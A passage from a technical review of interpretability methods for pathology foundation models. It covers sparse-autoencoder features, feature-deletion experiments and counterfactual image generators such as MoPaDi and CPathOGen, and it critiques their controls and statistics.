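Researchers have made very different choices in steps 1 and 2. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk et al., preprint, June 2026) presents PICASSO, an SAE trained on more than 120 million patches from 32 cancer types. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz et al., 2026) looks for features that depend on the scanner. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) studies the architecture of prostate glands.

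| Study | Encoder | Embedding length | Dictionary size | Sparsity rule | Training tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | PLUTO | 384 | 3,072 | L1 | Several diseases, H&E and antibody stains |
| Kim and colleagues | Virchow2 | 1,280 | 40,960 | TopK, 30 active | 32 cancer types |
| Witte and colleagues | H0-mini | 768 | 3,840 | L1 | Prostate cancer on two scanners |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | UNI2 | 1,536 | 2,048 | BatchTopK, 48 active on average | Prostate biopsies |

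A larger dictionary has more rare features. Le and colleagues found that features activating on fewer than 0.1% of images made up 0.3% of a dictionary with 384 features and 53% of one with 12,288. The larger dictionary still had far more features above that threshold, about 5,700 compared with 383. A rare feature may represent an unusual kind of tissue or just noise, and there are few images to check it on.

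The training tissue matters as much. With 3,072 features, 88% were rare when Le and colleagues trained on TCGA slides from three organs, but only 20% were rare when they trained on a more varied collection of 1.1 million patches. But 47% of the features from the varied collection responded specifically to antibody stains, so they are of little use for explaining a model of H&E slides.

### Features that follow plasma cells and lymphocytes

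PathAI's earlier work recovered nuclear properties with linear probes. For the SAE, Le and colleagues used software to count five types of cell in TCGA patches, then found the feature that correlated best with each count:

| Cell type | Correlation with the best feature |
|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 |
| Macrophages | 0.38 |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 |

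The plasma-cell feature had correlations below 0.1 with the other four counts. The best single number in the original embedding had a correlation of only 0.29 with the plasma-cell count, and it also rose with lymphocytes and macrophages. This comparison favored the SAE, because its best feature was chosen from 3,072 candidates and the embedding's best number from 384. But the difference is large, and the feature also tracked plasma cells on slides of other cancers from a separate collection.

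Le and colleagues repeated the analysis with DINO, a network of the same design trained on ordinary photographs. Its features correlated poorly with all the cell counts, and they conclude that the cell-type features are unique to the pathology model. Later evidence suggests that pathology and natural-image models differ in degree. Vilars and colleagues trained SAEs the same way on 11 encoders and scored how specifically groups of features tracked 52 cell types identified by gene activity. Eight pathology encoders scored 0.299 to 0.371, and three natural-image encoders scored 0.214 to 0.232.

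Vilars and colleagues also show why the feature with the highest correlation may have the wrong name. When they matched groups to kinds of cells by correlation alone, the 52 kinds shared only 34 to 43 groups, because some groups correlated with several kinds found in the same places. Penalising this overlap raised the number of groups to 46 to 51. The plasma-cell feature passed a similar check, but against only four alternatives.

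The features an SAE finds depend on the layer. In PLUTO's first six layers, features mostly correlated with colour. Cell-type features became stronger in the last six, and a clear plasma-cell feature appeared only at layer 10 of 12. Le and colleagues also compared images from one scanner model with images from all the others. The average activation of the cell-type features differed moderately between the two groups in early layers and hardly at all in the last layer.

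This is good evidence that those five features are robust to the scanner, but other features in the final embedding could still carry the scanner signal. The dictionary for the final layer includes features for blur and surgical ink, and probes that predict the hospital work well on the final embeddings of other encoders.

Le and colleagues left interventions to future work, so their study doesn't test whether any classifier uses these features. A 2025 version of the study, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, adds that some features still mix concepts.

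### When pathologists see one concept

*Histoscope* (2026) is a tool for inspecting SAE features, and its evaluation tested how coherent those features look to experts. The features came from a TopK autoencoder trained on UNI embeddings of colorectal tissue. The tool labelled a feature single-concept if it picked out one diagnostic class, and mixed otherwise. Two pathologists then judged panels of patches without seeing these labels.

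They found a single concept in 82% of the panels, including all 50 that the tool had labelled single-concept and 32 of the 38 it had labelled mixed. Their findings differed from the tool's labels mostly because the same structure can occur in several diagnostic classes, so whether a feature matches a class is a poor test of whether it has one meaning.

The pathologists' judgement also doesn't settle what a feature represents, because even a recognisable concept such as lymphocyte-rich tissue combines several properties. Panels of near neighbours in embedding space would probably look coherent too, without any SAE, so including them in the blinded test would show how much the sparse features add.

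### Class visualisations and activation atlases

Another way to find features without naming them first is to generate images from the model. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) did this with a linear classifier on top of UNI. To make a class visualisation, they started from random noise and adjusted the image 8,192 times to raise the score for one class, keeping the model's weights fixed.

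An activation atlas covers many kinds of tissue at once. Gustav and colleagues took activations from the 14th of UNI's 24 layers, arranged them on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and divided the plane into a grid. For each square, they averaged the activations and generated an image that nearly reproduced that average.

Four pathologists then tried to name the class of each image. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for real patches of nine colorectal tissue types, 0.58 for the atlas of the same tissue types, and 0.31 for the class visualisations. In the class visualisations, fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour were still recognisable, but stroma and muscle were hard to tell apart.

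For cancers, agreement depended on how finely the pathologists had to distinguish them:

| Atlas | Adenocarcinomas grouped together | Every cancer separate |
|---|---|---|
| Five cancers | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Eleven cancers | 0.37 | 0.11 |

In the class visualisations, pathologists mistook breast cancer for kidney cancer and lymphoma for sarcoma. Gustav and colleagues argue that these mistakes reflect real similarity between the cancers, since experts also agreed less on real patches of them. That can only be part of the explanation, because the classifier separated the classes well and so must have used differences that the pathologists couldn't see in the generated images. An unrecognisable image is therefore not evidence that the model has confused two cancers. A recognisable gland is a clue to what raises the class score, but Gustav and colleagues describe the images as exploratory summaries,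 not causal explanations.

### Deleting or scaling a feature

An SAE allows a more direct test, because a researcher can change one feature and rerun the classifier. To change the activation of feature $j$ from $z_j$ to $z_j'$, the researcher computes

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(z_j'-z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's direction. Setting $z_j'$ to 0 deletes the feature. This formula starts from the original embedding, so everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. The alternative is to pass the edited activations through the decoder, but the reconstruction error then changes the prediction as well. In that case, the fair baseline is the prediction from the unedited reconstruction.

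For a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$, deletion changes the log-odds by $-z_j(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$. This is the derivative used in TCAV multiplied by the activation, so it has the same weakness. In the two-number example, suppose the classifier's log-odds are half the nuclear size and don't depend on crowding. The patch (3, 4) has log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 82%. Deleting the combined feature leaves (0, 0), which has a probability of 50%. If a pathologist had named the feature "crowded nuclei", the result would seem to show that the classifier uses crowding.

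The control for TCAV vectors also applies here. If the researcher removes only the part of the feature's direction that is at right angles to the nuclear size direction, the probability stays at 82%.

### Interventions with PICASSO

PICASSO's reconstructions explain just over 80% of the variance in Virchow2 embeddings. Kim and colleagues also measured how much the reconstructions change the predictions of several classifiers. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was below 0.01. For a prediction of 50%, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 7 percentage points. Reconstruction therefore has little effect on average but could flip some borderline cases.

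They then examined a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They used integrated gradients to rank the features by contribution, then deleted them in that order from 1,000 images classified as tumour. Deleting the top five changed the prediction to normal in more than 80% of the images, so the classifier depends on something in those features.

Deleting features in random order had much less effect, but the strength of this control depends on which features could be selected. Only 30 of PICASSO's 40,960 features are active in any given patch. Five features drawn from the whole dictionary would almost never include an active one, so deleting them would usually change nothing. A fair control deletes other active features with similar activations.

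The names of the deleted features are also broad. Patches that strongly activate the top feature show cords and sheets of large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, plentiful cytoplasm and scattered lymphocytes. Deleting this feature shows that the classifier relies on the combination, but does not show whether it relies on the sheets or the nuclear size in particular.

Kim and colleagues got a clearer result by planting a shortcut. They trained a classifier on data in which tissue folds occurred with normal patches, then tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours. The classifier detected 99.0% of tumours with the original pairing but only 61.2% with the reversed one. Deleting five fold-related features, without retraining, raised detection on the reversed set to 95.0%. Because the shortcut was known in advance, this is strong evidence that the features contain a signal the classifier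 used. The edited classifier should also be tested on normal patches, because detection would also rise if the deletion pushed every prediction towards "tumour".

In the opposite test, Kim and colleagues raised the activations of lymphocyte features in the tumour regions of 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model predicted lower risk. They report a Mann–Whitney $U$ of 3,827, so an original slide had a higher predicted risk than an edited one in about 66% of all possible pairs. They also report a p-value of 4 × 10⁻³¹, but with 76 slides in each group this $U$ gives about 0.0005. A paired test would suit the design better, because each patient appears in both groups.

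The result suggests that the survival model uses the lymphocyte features. It fits the HIPPO experiments, in which adding lymphocyte-rich patches also lowered predicted risk. However, Kim and colleagues raised activations to as much as 10, and it would be useful to know how often real tumour patches reach that level. They also present the experiment as a simulated treatment, but it does not test whether giving patients more lymphocytes would help them.

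### Deleting features of gland architecture

Zafeiriou and colleagues used a better-matched control. Their model assigns Gleason patterns, which describe how far the glands of a prostate cancer have lost their normal structure. They trained an SAE without labels, then adjusted it using pathologists' outlines of structures such as cribriform glands (sheets of cells with several holes), cords of cells and solid groups. The adjustment linked 69 of the 2,048 features to six named structures, so the method combines discovered features with concepts chosen in advance.

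The grading network receives all 2,048 activations directly, so deleting some of them involves no reconstruction. Deleting the features named for a Gleason pattern removed 49% to 98% of the network's predictions of that pattern. For each pattern, deleting the named set had a larger effect than deleting any of 20 random sets of unnamed features matched to it in size and activity. If a named set were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of having the largest effect.

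This is the best evidence among these studies that a model uses features tied to tissue architecture. The features may still respond to other properties, since a cribriform gland differs from a normal one in its nuclei as well as its holes. Unnamed features can also be as active as the named ones but respond mostly to stroma, which should matter less for grading. Drawing the random sets from features active in the same tumour regions would be a stricter control.

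### Removing scanner features before training

EXPOSE deletes features for a different purpose. Witte and colleagues used 8,141 images of prostate cancer samples, each scanned on two scanners, and trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart from SAE features. They removed the features that pointed most strongly to scanner B, then trained a new classifier on scanner A's images to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. These are the AUROC values, in percent:

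| Test images | Original embeddings | All 3,840 SAE features | 340 features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Scanner B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Sample from another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| Thinner sections | 60.5 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thicker sections | 58.2 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Much longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

The SAE itself barely reduced accuracy, except on thinner sections. Removing 3,500 features raised the average on the four unfamiliar sets in the lower rows to 62.2, from 61.4 with the original embeddings. Witte and colleagues attribute the gain to removing scanner-related information.

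The largest gain in the table came on samples from another part of the prostate, which had the same scanner, staining and thickness as the training images, so removing a scanner signal can't easily explain it. A classifier with 340 inputs may overfit less than one with 3,840, and removing 3,500 random features would test this. Witte and colleagues did compare with random removal for a measure based on neighbours in embedding space, and there removing scanner features helped more than removing random ones.

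Because they trained a new classifier after each removal, the experiment doesn't test what an existing classifier uses.

### Whether the same features return

A feature that disappears when the SAE is retrained is a risky basis for an explanation. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite work on other networks in which SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points produced different sets of features.

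Limited evidence from pathology suggests that some features recur across separately trained SAEs. Le and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two collections and found a plasma-cell feature in both, with activations that correlated at 0.96. For a feature representing macrophages filled with black carbon, the correlation was 0.91. These two selected examples don't show what share of the 3,072 features would recur. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested maps that add up several features, and five of their six maps kept their accuracy across repeated training, including with new SAEs. A group of features can be stable even if training divides it up differently each time.

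A simple check is to train five SAEs, match each feature to its closest counterpart in the other four, and report the correlations for the whole dictionary. The deletion test should give a similar result with each matched version of a feature.

### Do any features track cell arrangement?

Some features have names that suggest they respond to how cells are arranged. Le and colleagues found one for circular clusters of tumour cells, and PICASSO has several for glandular, solid and cribriform growth. A map for cribriform glands from Zafeiriou and colleagues detected them in biopsies from another hospital with an AUROC of 0.849. SAE features can therefore track the gland architecture that pathologists recognise.

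This doesn't yet show that a feature tracks the positions of cells. The names are based on example patches, cell counts, gene activity and pathologists' outlines, none of which separates the arrangement of cells from their density and nuclear morphology. The 52 identities that Vilars and colleagues tested are all kinds of cells, so a high score there can't show whether a feature tracks position either.

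Patch width limits these features too. Le and colleagues used patches 56 µm wide, which are too narrow to contain the 80 µm gland in the earlier example, while PICASSO's 128 µm patches can show small glands and local clustering.

A partial correlation would be a reasonable first test. Suppose a feature's activation correlates at 0.5 with the clustering of nuclei and at 0.7 with their density, and clustering and density correlate at 0.6 with each other. The correlation with clustering after adjusting for density is

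$$\frac{0.5-0.7\times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.6^2)}}\approx 0.14$$

In this case, most of the apparent link to arrangement comes from density. The same adjustment should also include cell types, nuclear size and stain. If a clear correlation remains on new patients, the next step is to delete the feature from patches with equal cell counts and check whether a fixed classifier's prediction changes.

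## Changing the tissue image and recording the prediction

Deleting a feature from an embedding may produce an embedding that doesn't correspond to any real tissue. Researchers can instead use a generative model to change the image itself, then compare the classifier's predictions on the original and the altered version, called a counterfactual image. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues altered slides by adding and removing whole patches, whereas a generative model can change what is inside a patch.

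Some researchers have software alter an image until the classifier makes a chosen prediction, then look at what changed. Others choose the change in advance, such as larger nuclei, and record its effect on the prediction.

Both methods can mislead, as shown by Model A from the four-tumour example, which uses glands and ignores nuclear width. Suppose the image generator has learned from real tumours that large nuclei and missing glands go together, so it never produces one without the other. Starting from a low-grade tumour, searching for an image that the model classifies as high-grade would produce large nuclei and few glands, and a pathologist might attribute the prediction to the nuclei. Requesting larger nuclei would also remove glands, so the prediction would flip and the nuclei would again seem responsible. But someone who requested only larger nuclei knows that the glands should have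 stayed the same and can detect the error by measuring them, which isn't possible with a search because it doesn't specify what should stay the same.

### MoPaDi: editing a patch until the prediction flips

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, search for flipped predictions with a tool called MoPaDi. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn noise into a new image step by step. The procedure is:

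1. Train an encoder and a diffusion model together. The encoder turns a patch into 512 numbers, and the diffusion model redraws the patch from them.
2. Train a classifier on these numbers. For slide-level labels, the classifier is a transformer that pools many patches.
3. Select the five patches that contribute most to a slide's prediction.
4. For each patch, find the direction in which a small change to its 512 numbers would raise the score of the other class fastest.
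5. Move the numbers in that direction and redraw the patch. Repeat with larger steps.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}=\mathbf{z}+512\,\alpha\,\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\,s_c(\mathbf{z})$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ contains the patch's numbers, $s_c$ is the classifier's score for the target class, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. Each redrawing starts from a noise pattern that MoPaDi computes from the original patch, which helps to preserve details unrelated to the edit.

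The classifier has to use MoPaDi's own encoder, so the method doesn't directly explain an existing classifier built on UNI or Virchow2. Here is how the slide-level classifiers performed, with the highest reported share of edited patches that flipped:

| Task | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, external patients | Patches that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsatellite instability, colorectal cancer | 0.73 | 0.67 | Most |
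| Two types of liver cancer | 0.96 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Two types of lung cancer | 0.91 | 0.77 | 98.8% |
| Lobular or ductal breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.70 | About 97% |

The high flip rates are unsurprising because each edit follows the classifier's gradient, and Žigutytė and colleagues chose the range of $\alpha$ by increasing it until most edited images flipped. The classifier also scored each edited patch alone, so a flip doesn't show that the prediction for the whole slide would change.

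### What pathologists saw in the edited patches

Doctors test colorectal cancers for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Three pathologists compared 52 original patches with their edited versions. In edits towards high instability, glands disappeared, and solid growth and mucin increased. Edits in the opposite direction had the opposite effects. Software also found more immune cells in the edits towards high instability. These changes fit what pathologists already know about tumours with high instability.

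The survey counted a feature as present if any of the three pathologists ticked it, which is a lenient rule. If each pathologist independently ticked a feature by mistake 10% of the time, the survey would count it as present in 27% of the images where it was absent.

The breast cancer edits are the most relevant to cell arrangement, which differs between lobular and ductal tumours. Two raters reviewed eight examples in each direction. When MoPaDi edited ductal cancer towards lobular, tumour cells appeared singly in all eight examples and glands were missing in seven, but the nucleoli (dark spots inside the nuclei) also became less prominent in all eight. In the other direction, both raters saw darker nuclei in five examples, while larger nests of tumour cells appeared in only two. Because arrangement and nuclear morphology changed together, these edits can't show which of them changed the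 prediction.

Features that remain after the prediction flips can also be informative. Some lung patches that MoPaDi had edited from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma kept clear squamous features, such as abnormal nuclei pressed against each other. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may prioritize other features. It could still use the squamous features, but they didn't outweigh the rest of the edit.

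Four raters also judged 150 real and 150 generated patches without knowing which were which. They mistook 41.7% of the generated patches for real ones, so the images were often convincing. The raters still did better than guessing, and they identified real patches more accurately than generated ones.

### How much of the edit was stain?

Many of the edited colorectal patches also changed colour in ways that resembled differences between hospitals. To estimate how much the colour change mattered, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids from each pair of original and edited patches, one with the original tissue and the edited stain, and the other with the edited tissue and the original stain. They then calculated Shapley values for stain and morphology, which average the effect of changing each factor before and after the other.

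Suppose the classifier's score is 0 for the original image, 1 with only the stain changed, 6 with only the tissue morphology changed, and 9 with both changed. Changing the stain adds 1 with the original morphology and 3 with the edited morphology, so stain contributes the average, 2. Changing the morphology adds 6 with the original stain and 8 with the changed stain, so morphology contributes 7. The two contributions add up to the total change of 9.

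For edits towards high instability, the score rose by a median of 8.9. Morphology contributed a median of 7.4 and stain 1.1, and morphology contributed more in every patient. This is good evidence that the edits work mostly through the tissue. But stain's contribution isn't negligible, because a rise of 1.1 would move a prediction from 50% to 75% if the other class's score stayed the same.

Žigutytė and colleagues call the split approximate because the stain-transfer software can't separate stain and tissue perfectly. "Morphology" covers everything except stain, including the number and arrangement of cells and the size of their nuclei.

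### Earlier image pairs from a class label

Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, used an older kind of generator, a conditional generative adversarial network. It trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The generator receives a class label and a seed, a list of random numbers that determines roughly what the image looks like. Using the same seed with two labels produces a matched pair of images, such as an adenocarcinoma and a squamous cell carcinoma with a similar layout.

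Dolezal and colleagues then ran a separately trained classifier on 1,000 pairs for each task. They kept the pairs in which it gave both images the intended class:

| Task | Strong agreement | Weak agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 31.1% | 27.0% | 41.9% |
| Oestrogen receptor in breast cancer | 25.9% | 10.0% | 64.1% |
| HPV in head and neck cancer | 33.6% | 23.9% | 42.6% |
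| Gene activity in thyroid tumours | 41.2% | 36.2% | 22.6% |

The generator learned from the labels, and the classifier only selected among the generator's images. A selected pair therefore shows how the classes differ in the training data, and the classifier may have responded to any one of those differences. For the thyroid task, two classifiers with different architectures selected about 91% of the same pairs, so the pairs would be little help in finding out whether the two networks work differently.

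Some lung pairs with strong agreement contained no tumour. They differed in the amount of dead tissue or in the stroma, and some of the squamous images had an orange tint. Dolezal and colleagues adjusted the stain before classification, which should have reduced the effect of the tint. Even so, these pairs suggest that the classifier may not depend on tumour cells.

They also gave different layers of the generator different labels, to get closer to a controlled change. In one thyroid example, changing the label for layers 4 to 6 made the follicles (the tissue's round, hollow structures) smaller and less varied, but the prediction didn't move towards the new class. Changing it for layers 7 to 9 lightened the nuclei slightly and made the image pinker, and the prediction did move. The classifier seems to have responded more to nuclear texture or colour here than to the change in the follicles.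 One image can't establish a general rule, and the layers don't separate nuclear texture from colour.

### Editing whole slides

MoPaDi edits patches one at a time. *SCALE* extends the search to whole slides, using its sparse autoencoder and a diffusion model from *PixCell* (2025). It finds the autoencoder feature most strongly associated with the target class and takes the ten patches that activate this feature most. It averages all the feature activations of these patches, then shifts the slide's high-attention patches towards that average. The diffusion model redraws the shifted patches in overlapping windows to avoid visible seams, and the slide classifier runs again on the result.

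The amount of tissue that must be edited to change the prediction varies greatly. Editing about 6% of the patches on normal colon slides brought the predicted probability of tumour close to 100%, while normal kidney slides needed about 25%. Editing HPV-positive head and neck tumours towards HPV-negative brought the predicted probability of HPV-negative close to 100% when half the patches had changed. In the opposite direction, the probability of HPV-positive reached only about 70% even after every patch had changed. The classifier may use signs of HPV that the chosen feature doesn't include, or the generator may draw them poorly.

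Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists assessing each case. In 58 of 60 assessments, they judged the edited image closer to the target class than the original. In 55 of 60, they found it more plausible than the results of two simpler editing methods, although this comparison didn't include real tissue. These results suggest that the edits produce recognisable tumour or HPV-related tissue. A good tumour classifier should change its prediction when an edit adds a tumour, so the change alone doesn't show which property of the tumour it uses. The average of ten patches carries over everything they have in common.

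This method also risks circularity, because UNI2 embeddings both guide the generator and serve as the classifier's input. The generator could shift the UNI2 embedding as requested by adding something a pathologist wouldn't notice. Testing the edited images on classifiers with other encoders is a partial check. Žigutytė and colleagues tested their edited colorectal patches on classifiers built on UNI2, CONCH and Virchow2, and all three classifiers' predictions moved in the intended direction. This makes it unlikely that the edits only exploit a quirk of UNI2. But all the classifiers learned from the same training slides, so they may share a shortcut.

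*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a change in a generated image can reflect the classifier, what the generator has learned about how images look, or an artefact of the search. Its method therefore uses no generator and instead copies influential pixel values from similar images that the classifier places in the target class. On tissue, the copied pixels might cut across cells and glands, which could again produce unnatural images.

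### CPathOGen: requesting one change at a time

Singhal and Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, begin with the change instead of the prediction. They trained a diffusion model on about 1.4 million breast cancer patches from 1,114 patients. Each patch is 256 µm wide, and two inputs control what the model draws:

- A cell map has five layers, for tumour, inflammatory, epithelial, stromal and dead cells. Each layer marks the centres of one cell type.
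- A list of 16 numbers describes the nuclei as a group. It gives the average and spread of their area, perimeter, elongation, solidity (which falls when an outline has dents), texture, and red, green and blue values.

CellViT++ extracted both training inputs, the map and the 16 numbers, from real patches. The diffusion model receives the map alongside the noisy image, so the map can control where cells appear. The 16 numbers rescale the network's internal activations across the whole patch, so they can't enlarge tumour nuclei while leaving lymphocytes unchanged.

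To test the effect of arrangement, the model draws two images:

$$x^{(0)}=G(S,\mathbf{m},\epsilon),\qquad x^{(1)}=G(S',\mathbf{m},\epsilon)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $S$ is the original cell map, $S'$ is the map with some cells moved, $\mathbf{m}$ contains the 16 numbers, and $\epsilon$ is the starting noise. To test nuclear size, the researcher changes $\mathbf{m}$ and keeps $S$ fixed. Using the same $\epsilon$ for both images removes much of the random variation between them.

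Some noise patterns produce images that follow the map more closely than others do, so Singhal and Rai generate eight candidate images for each map and keep the one whose detected cells match it best. This selection doesn't use the model under test, so it can't favour images that happen to change that model's predictions. Unlike CPathOGen, MoPaDi relies on the classifier at every step of an edit.

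### Do the images show what the researcher requested?

Before testing any classifier, Singhal and Rai ran segmentation software on generated images for 1,000 cell maps and compared the detected cells with the requested ones:

| Check | CellViT++ | HoVer-Net | StarDist | Unrelated real patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cell count (rank correlation) | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.928 | −0.031 |
| Count of each cell type (rank correlation) | 0.612 | 0.525 | | −0.020 |
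| Cells within 12.5 µm of the requested position (F1) | 0.726 | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.134 |

CellViT++ also supplied the training maps and selected the images, which gives it an advantage. The HoVer-Net scores are a fairer test, and they confirm that the generator follows the requested total closely. StarDist's higher score for position isn't directly comparable with the others, because StarDist ignores cell types, while the other two tools count a cell as correct only if its type also matches.

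The generator is much less reliable at producing the right number of each cell type. Part of the gap comes from segmentation errors and from differences in how the tools define cell types, and dead cells are too rare for a stable estimate. The correlation is an average over five cell types, so it could be higher or lower for immune cells alone. Their correlation matters because an experiment that moves immune cells needs to keep their number the same.

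A tolerance of 12.5 µm is also loose, since many nuclei are smaller than that. The generator could pass this check and still lose much of the clustering at 10 µm.

Singhal and Rai compared the generated patches with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features of an image network. The distance from real patches was 42.9 without selection and 36.7 for the selected patches. The distance between two sets of real patches was 16.4, so the generated patches still differ measurably from real ones.

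The controls for nuclear morphology and colour were changed one at a time, in five steps from two standard deviations below the starting value to two above. The measured size, elongation, texture and colour followed the requested order, with a median rank correlation of 1.0. Solidity was less reliable, at 0.9 when measured with CellViT++ and HoVer-Net but 0.5 with StarDist. Rank correlation measures only whether the steps came out in the right order, so nuclei that grew by a tenth of the requested amount at every step would also score 1.0.

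These checks cover the requested feature. Singhal and Rai don't report how much nuclear colour changes when someone requests larger nuclei. They also report no measurements confirming that immune-cell counts stay the same when only the positions in the map change.

### How the predictions responded

They then tested three frozen encoders on the images. A logistic regression on each encoder's embeddings predicted which of four PAM50 subtypes a breast cancer belonged to. PAM50 classifies breast cancers by the activity of 50 genes. The AUC was 0.758 for ResNet-50, 0.832 for CTransPath and 0.869 for UNI2.

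Total variation distance measures how much a prediction changes. It is half the sum of the changes in the four probabilities:

$$d=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{4}\big|p_c^{(1)}-p_c^{(0)}\big|$$

If one subtype falls from 50% to 30% and another rises from 30% to 50%, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. These are the average distances for each change:

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2 |
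|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear enlargement | 0.1647 | 0.1883 | 0.2596 |
| More irregular nuclei | 0.1759 | 0.1852 | 0.2321 |
| Number of immune cells | 0.1672 | 0.1993 | 0.2567 |
| Immune cells moved, counts unchanged | 0.1126 | 0.1194 | 0.1582 |
| Stain brightness | 0.1687 | 0.2181 | 0.2456 |
| Rotation of the image | 0.1203 | 0.0846 | 0.1089 |

In the rearrangement test (fourth row), Singhal and Rai moved immune cells in the map from among the tumour cells to separate areas, without changing the number of either. This had the smallest effect of the four biological changes in all three encoders. For UNI2, it changed the predicted subtype in 24% of cases, compared with 36% for nuclear enlargement.

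An average distance of 0.1582 is hard to interpret on its own because the distance can never be negative, so random fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. Rotating the image shows roughly how much a prediction changes when the tissue stays the same. For UNI2, moving immune cells had about 1.5 times the effect of rotation. For ResNet-50, it had slightly less effect than rotation, so there is little sign that this classifier responds to where immune cells are.

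Singhal and Rai also tested four models that predict survival from 16 patches per patient. They changed only one patch at a time, so all the effects were small. Moving immune cells again had the smallest effect of the four biological changes in every model. The contrast was clearest in PathLUPI, a pretrained model, where changing the number of immune cells had an average effect of 0.0201, compared with 0.0052 for moving them. PathLUPI predicted survival only modestly better than chance, with a C-index (the survival version of AUROC) of 0.598.

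### The Biology-to-Nuisance Ratio

To summarise the results, Singhal and Rai divide the average effect of the four biological changes by the average effect of the two nuisance changes, stain brightness and rotation. For UNI2 and breast cancer subtype, this gives

$$\frac{(0.2596+0.2321+0.2567+0.1582)/4}{(0.2456+0.1089)/2}=\frac{0.2267}{0.1773}\approx 1.28$$

A value above 1 means that the model responds more, on average, to these biological changes than to these nuisances. All three encoders scored above 1. But the result depends on including rotation, which had much less effect than stain. With stain as the only nuisance, the ratio for UNI2 is 0.2267 / 0.2456 = 0.92. The same calculation for the other encoders gives:

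| Encoder | Published ratio | Stain only | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| CTransPath | 1.14 | 0.79 | 2.05 |
| UNI2 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 2.08 |

The stain column matters more to someone worried about differences between hospitals, and every encoder's ratio falls below 1 there. PathLUPI's ratio for survival also falls, from 1.76 to about 1.30 with stain alone, but it stays above 1 because PathLUPI responds strongly to the number of immune cells. The published 95% confidence interval for UNI2, 1.25 to 1.31, accounts for variation between patients but not for the choice of nuisances, since it assumes the same two throughout.

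The effect of each change also depends on how large a change the researcher requests, so the low ratios don't prove that stain affects these classifiers more than biology does on real slides.

### Comparing changes of different sizes

The controls for nuclei and colour move by one or two standard deviations, but changes to the cell map have no such common scale. It is therefore unclear whether moving immune cells from mixed to separate areas is a larger or smaller change than enlarging the nuclei.

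Differences in the size of the edits could change which feature appears to matter more to UNI2. Enlarging the nuclei increases their size by an average of 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose, hypothetically, that moving the immune cells changes the degree of mixing by only 0.5 standard deviations of its variation among real patches, and that effects are proportional to the size of the change. The effect per standard deviation would then be 0.2596 / 1.5 ≈ 0.17 for nuclear size and 0.1582 / 0.5 ≈ 0.32 for mixing, which would reverse the ranking. Measuring the cross-type pair correlation in real and generated patches would show how much the mixing actually changed.

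The average also hides differences between patches. On a patch with three lymphocytes, the generator can add dozens more, but a rearrangement can move only three. If many test patches had few immune cells, the average effect of moving them would be small even for a model that responds strongly to their positions. Plotting the effect against the number of immune cells would show whether this happened.

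### Changes that nobody requested

A control can also affect more than the property it is meant to set. *PixCell* lets users combine a cell map with a UNI2 embedding that sets the tissue's appearance. The embedding also carries some information about the number and layout of the cells, so it can conflict with the map, and some images then don't follow the map exactly. CPathOGen's 16 numbers can carry much less of this information, but the generator may still have learned that patches with large nuclei usually have other properties, such as less stroma between the cells.

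Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can produce unrealistic cells. For example, enlarging nuclei without moving their centres can make them overlap in ways that real cells rarely do. *Explainable Pathomics Feature Visualization via Correlation-aware Conditional Feature Editing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a user change one measured cell feature and automatically adjusts the features that correlate with it, so that the edited cells stay within the range of real ones. The images should be more realistic, but a changed prediction can't be attributed to one feature.

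Innani and colleagues warn that edits can violate biological constraints on nuclear shape and tissue organisation, and that interpreting them requires expert review. Singhal and Rai leave expert review and tests on slides from outside TCGA to future work.

Both images in a CPathOGen pair are synthetic, so the effect of an artefact present in both may partly cancel out. But a classifier trained on real tissue could be unusually sensitive or insensitive to changes in synthetic tissue. A simple check is to extract the map and the 16 numbers from a real patch, generate a new patch from them, and compare the classifier's predictions for the two patches. If these predictions differ more than those for the edited pairs, the measured effects may not apply to real slides.

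### Testing more than one rearrangement

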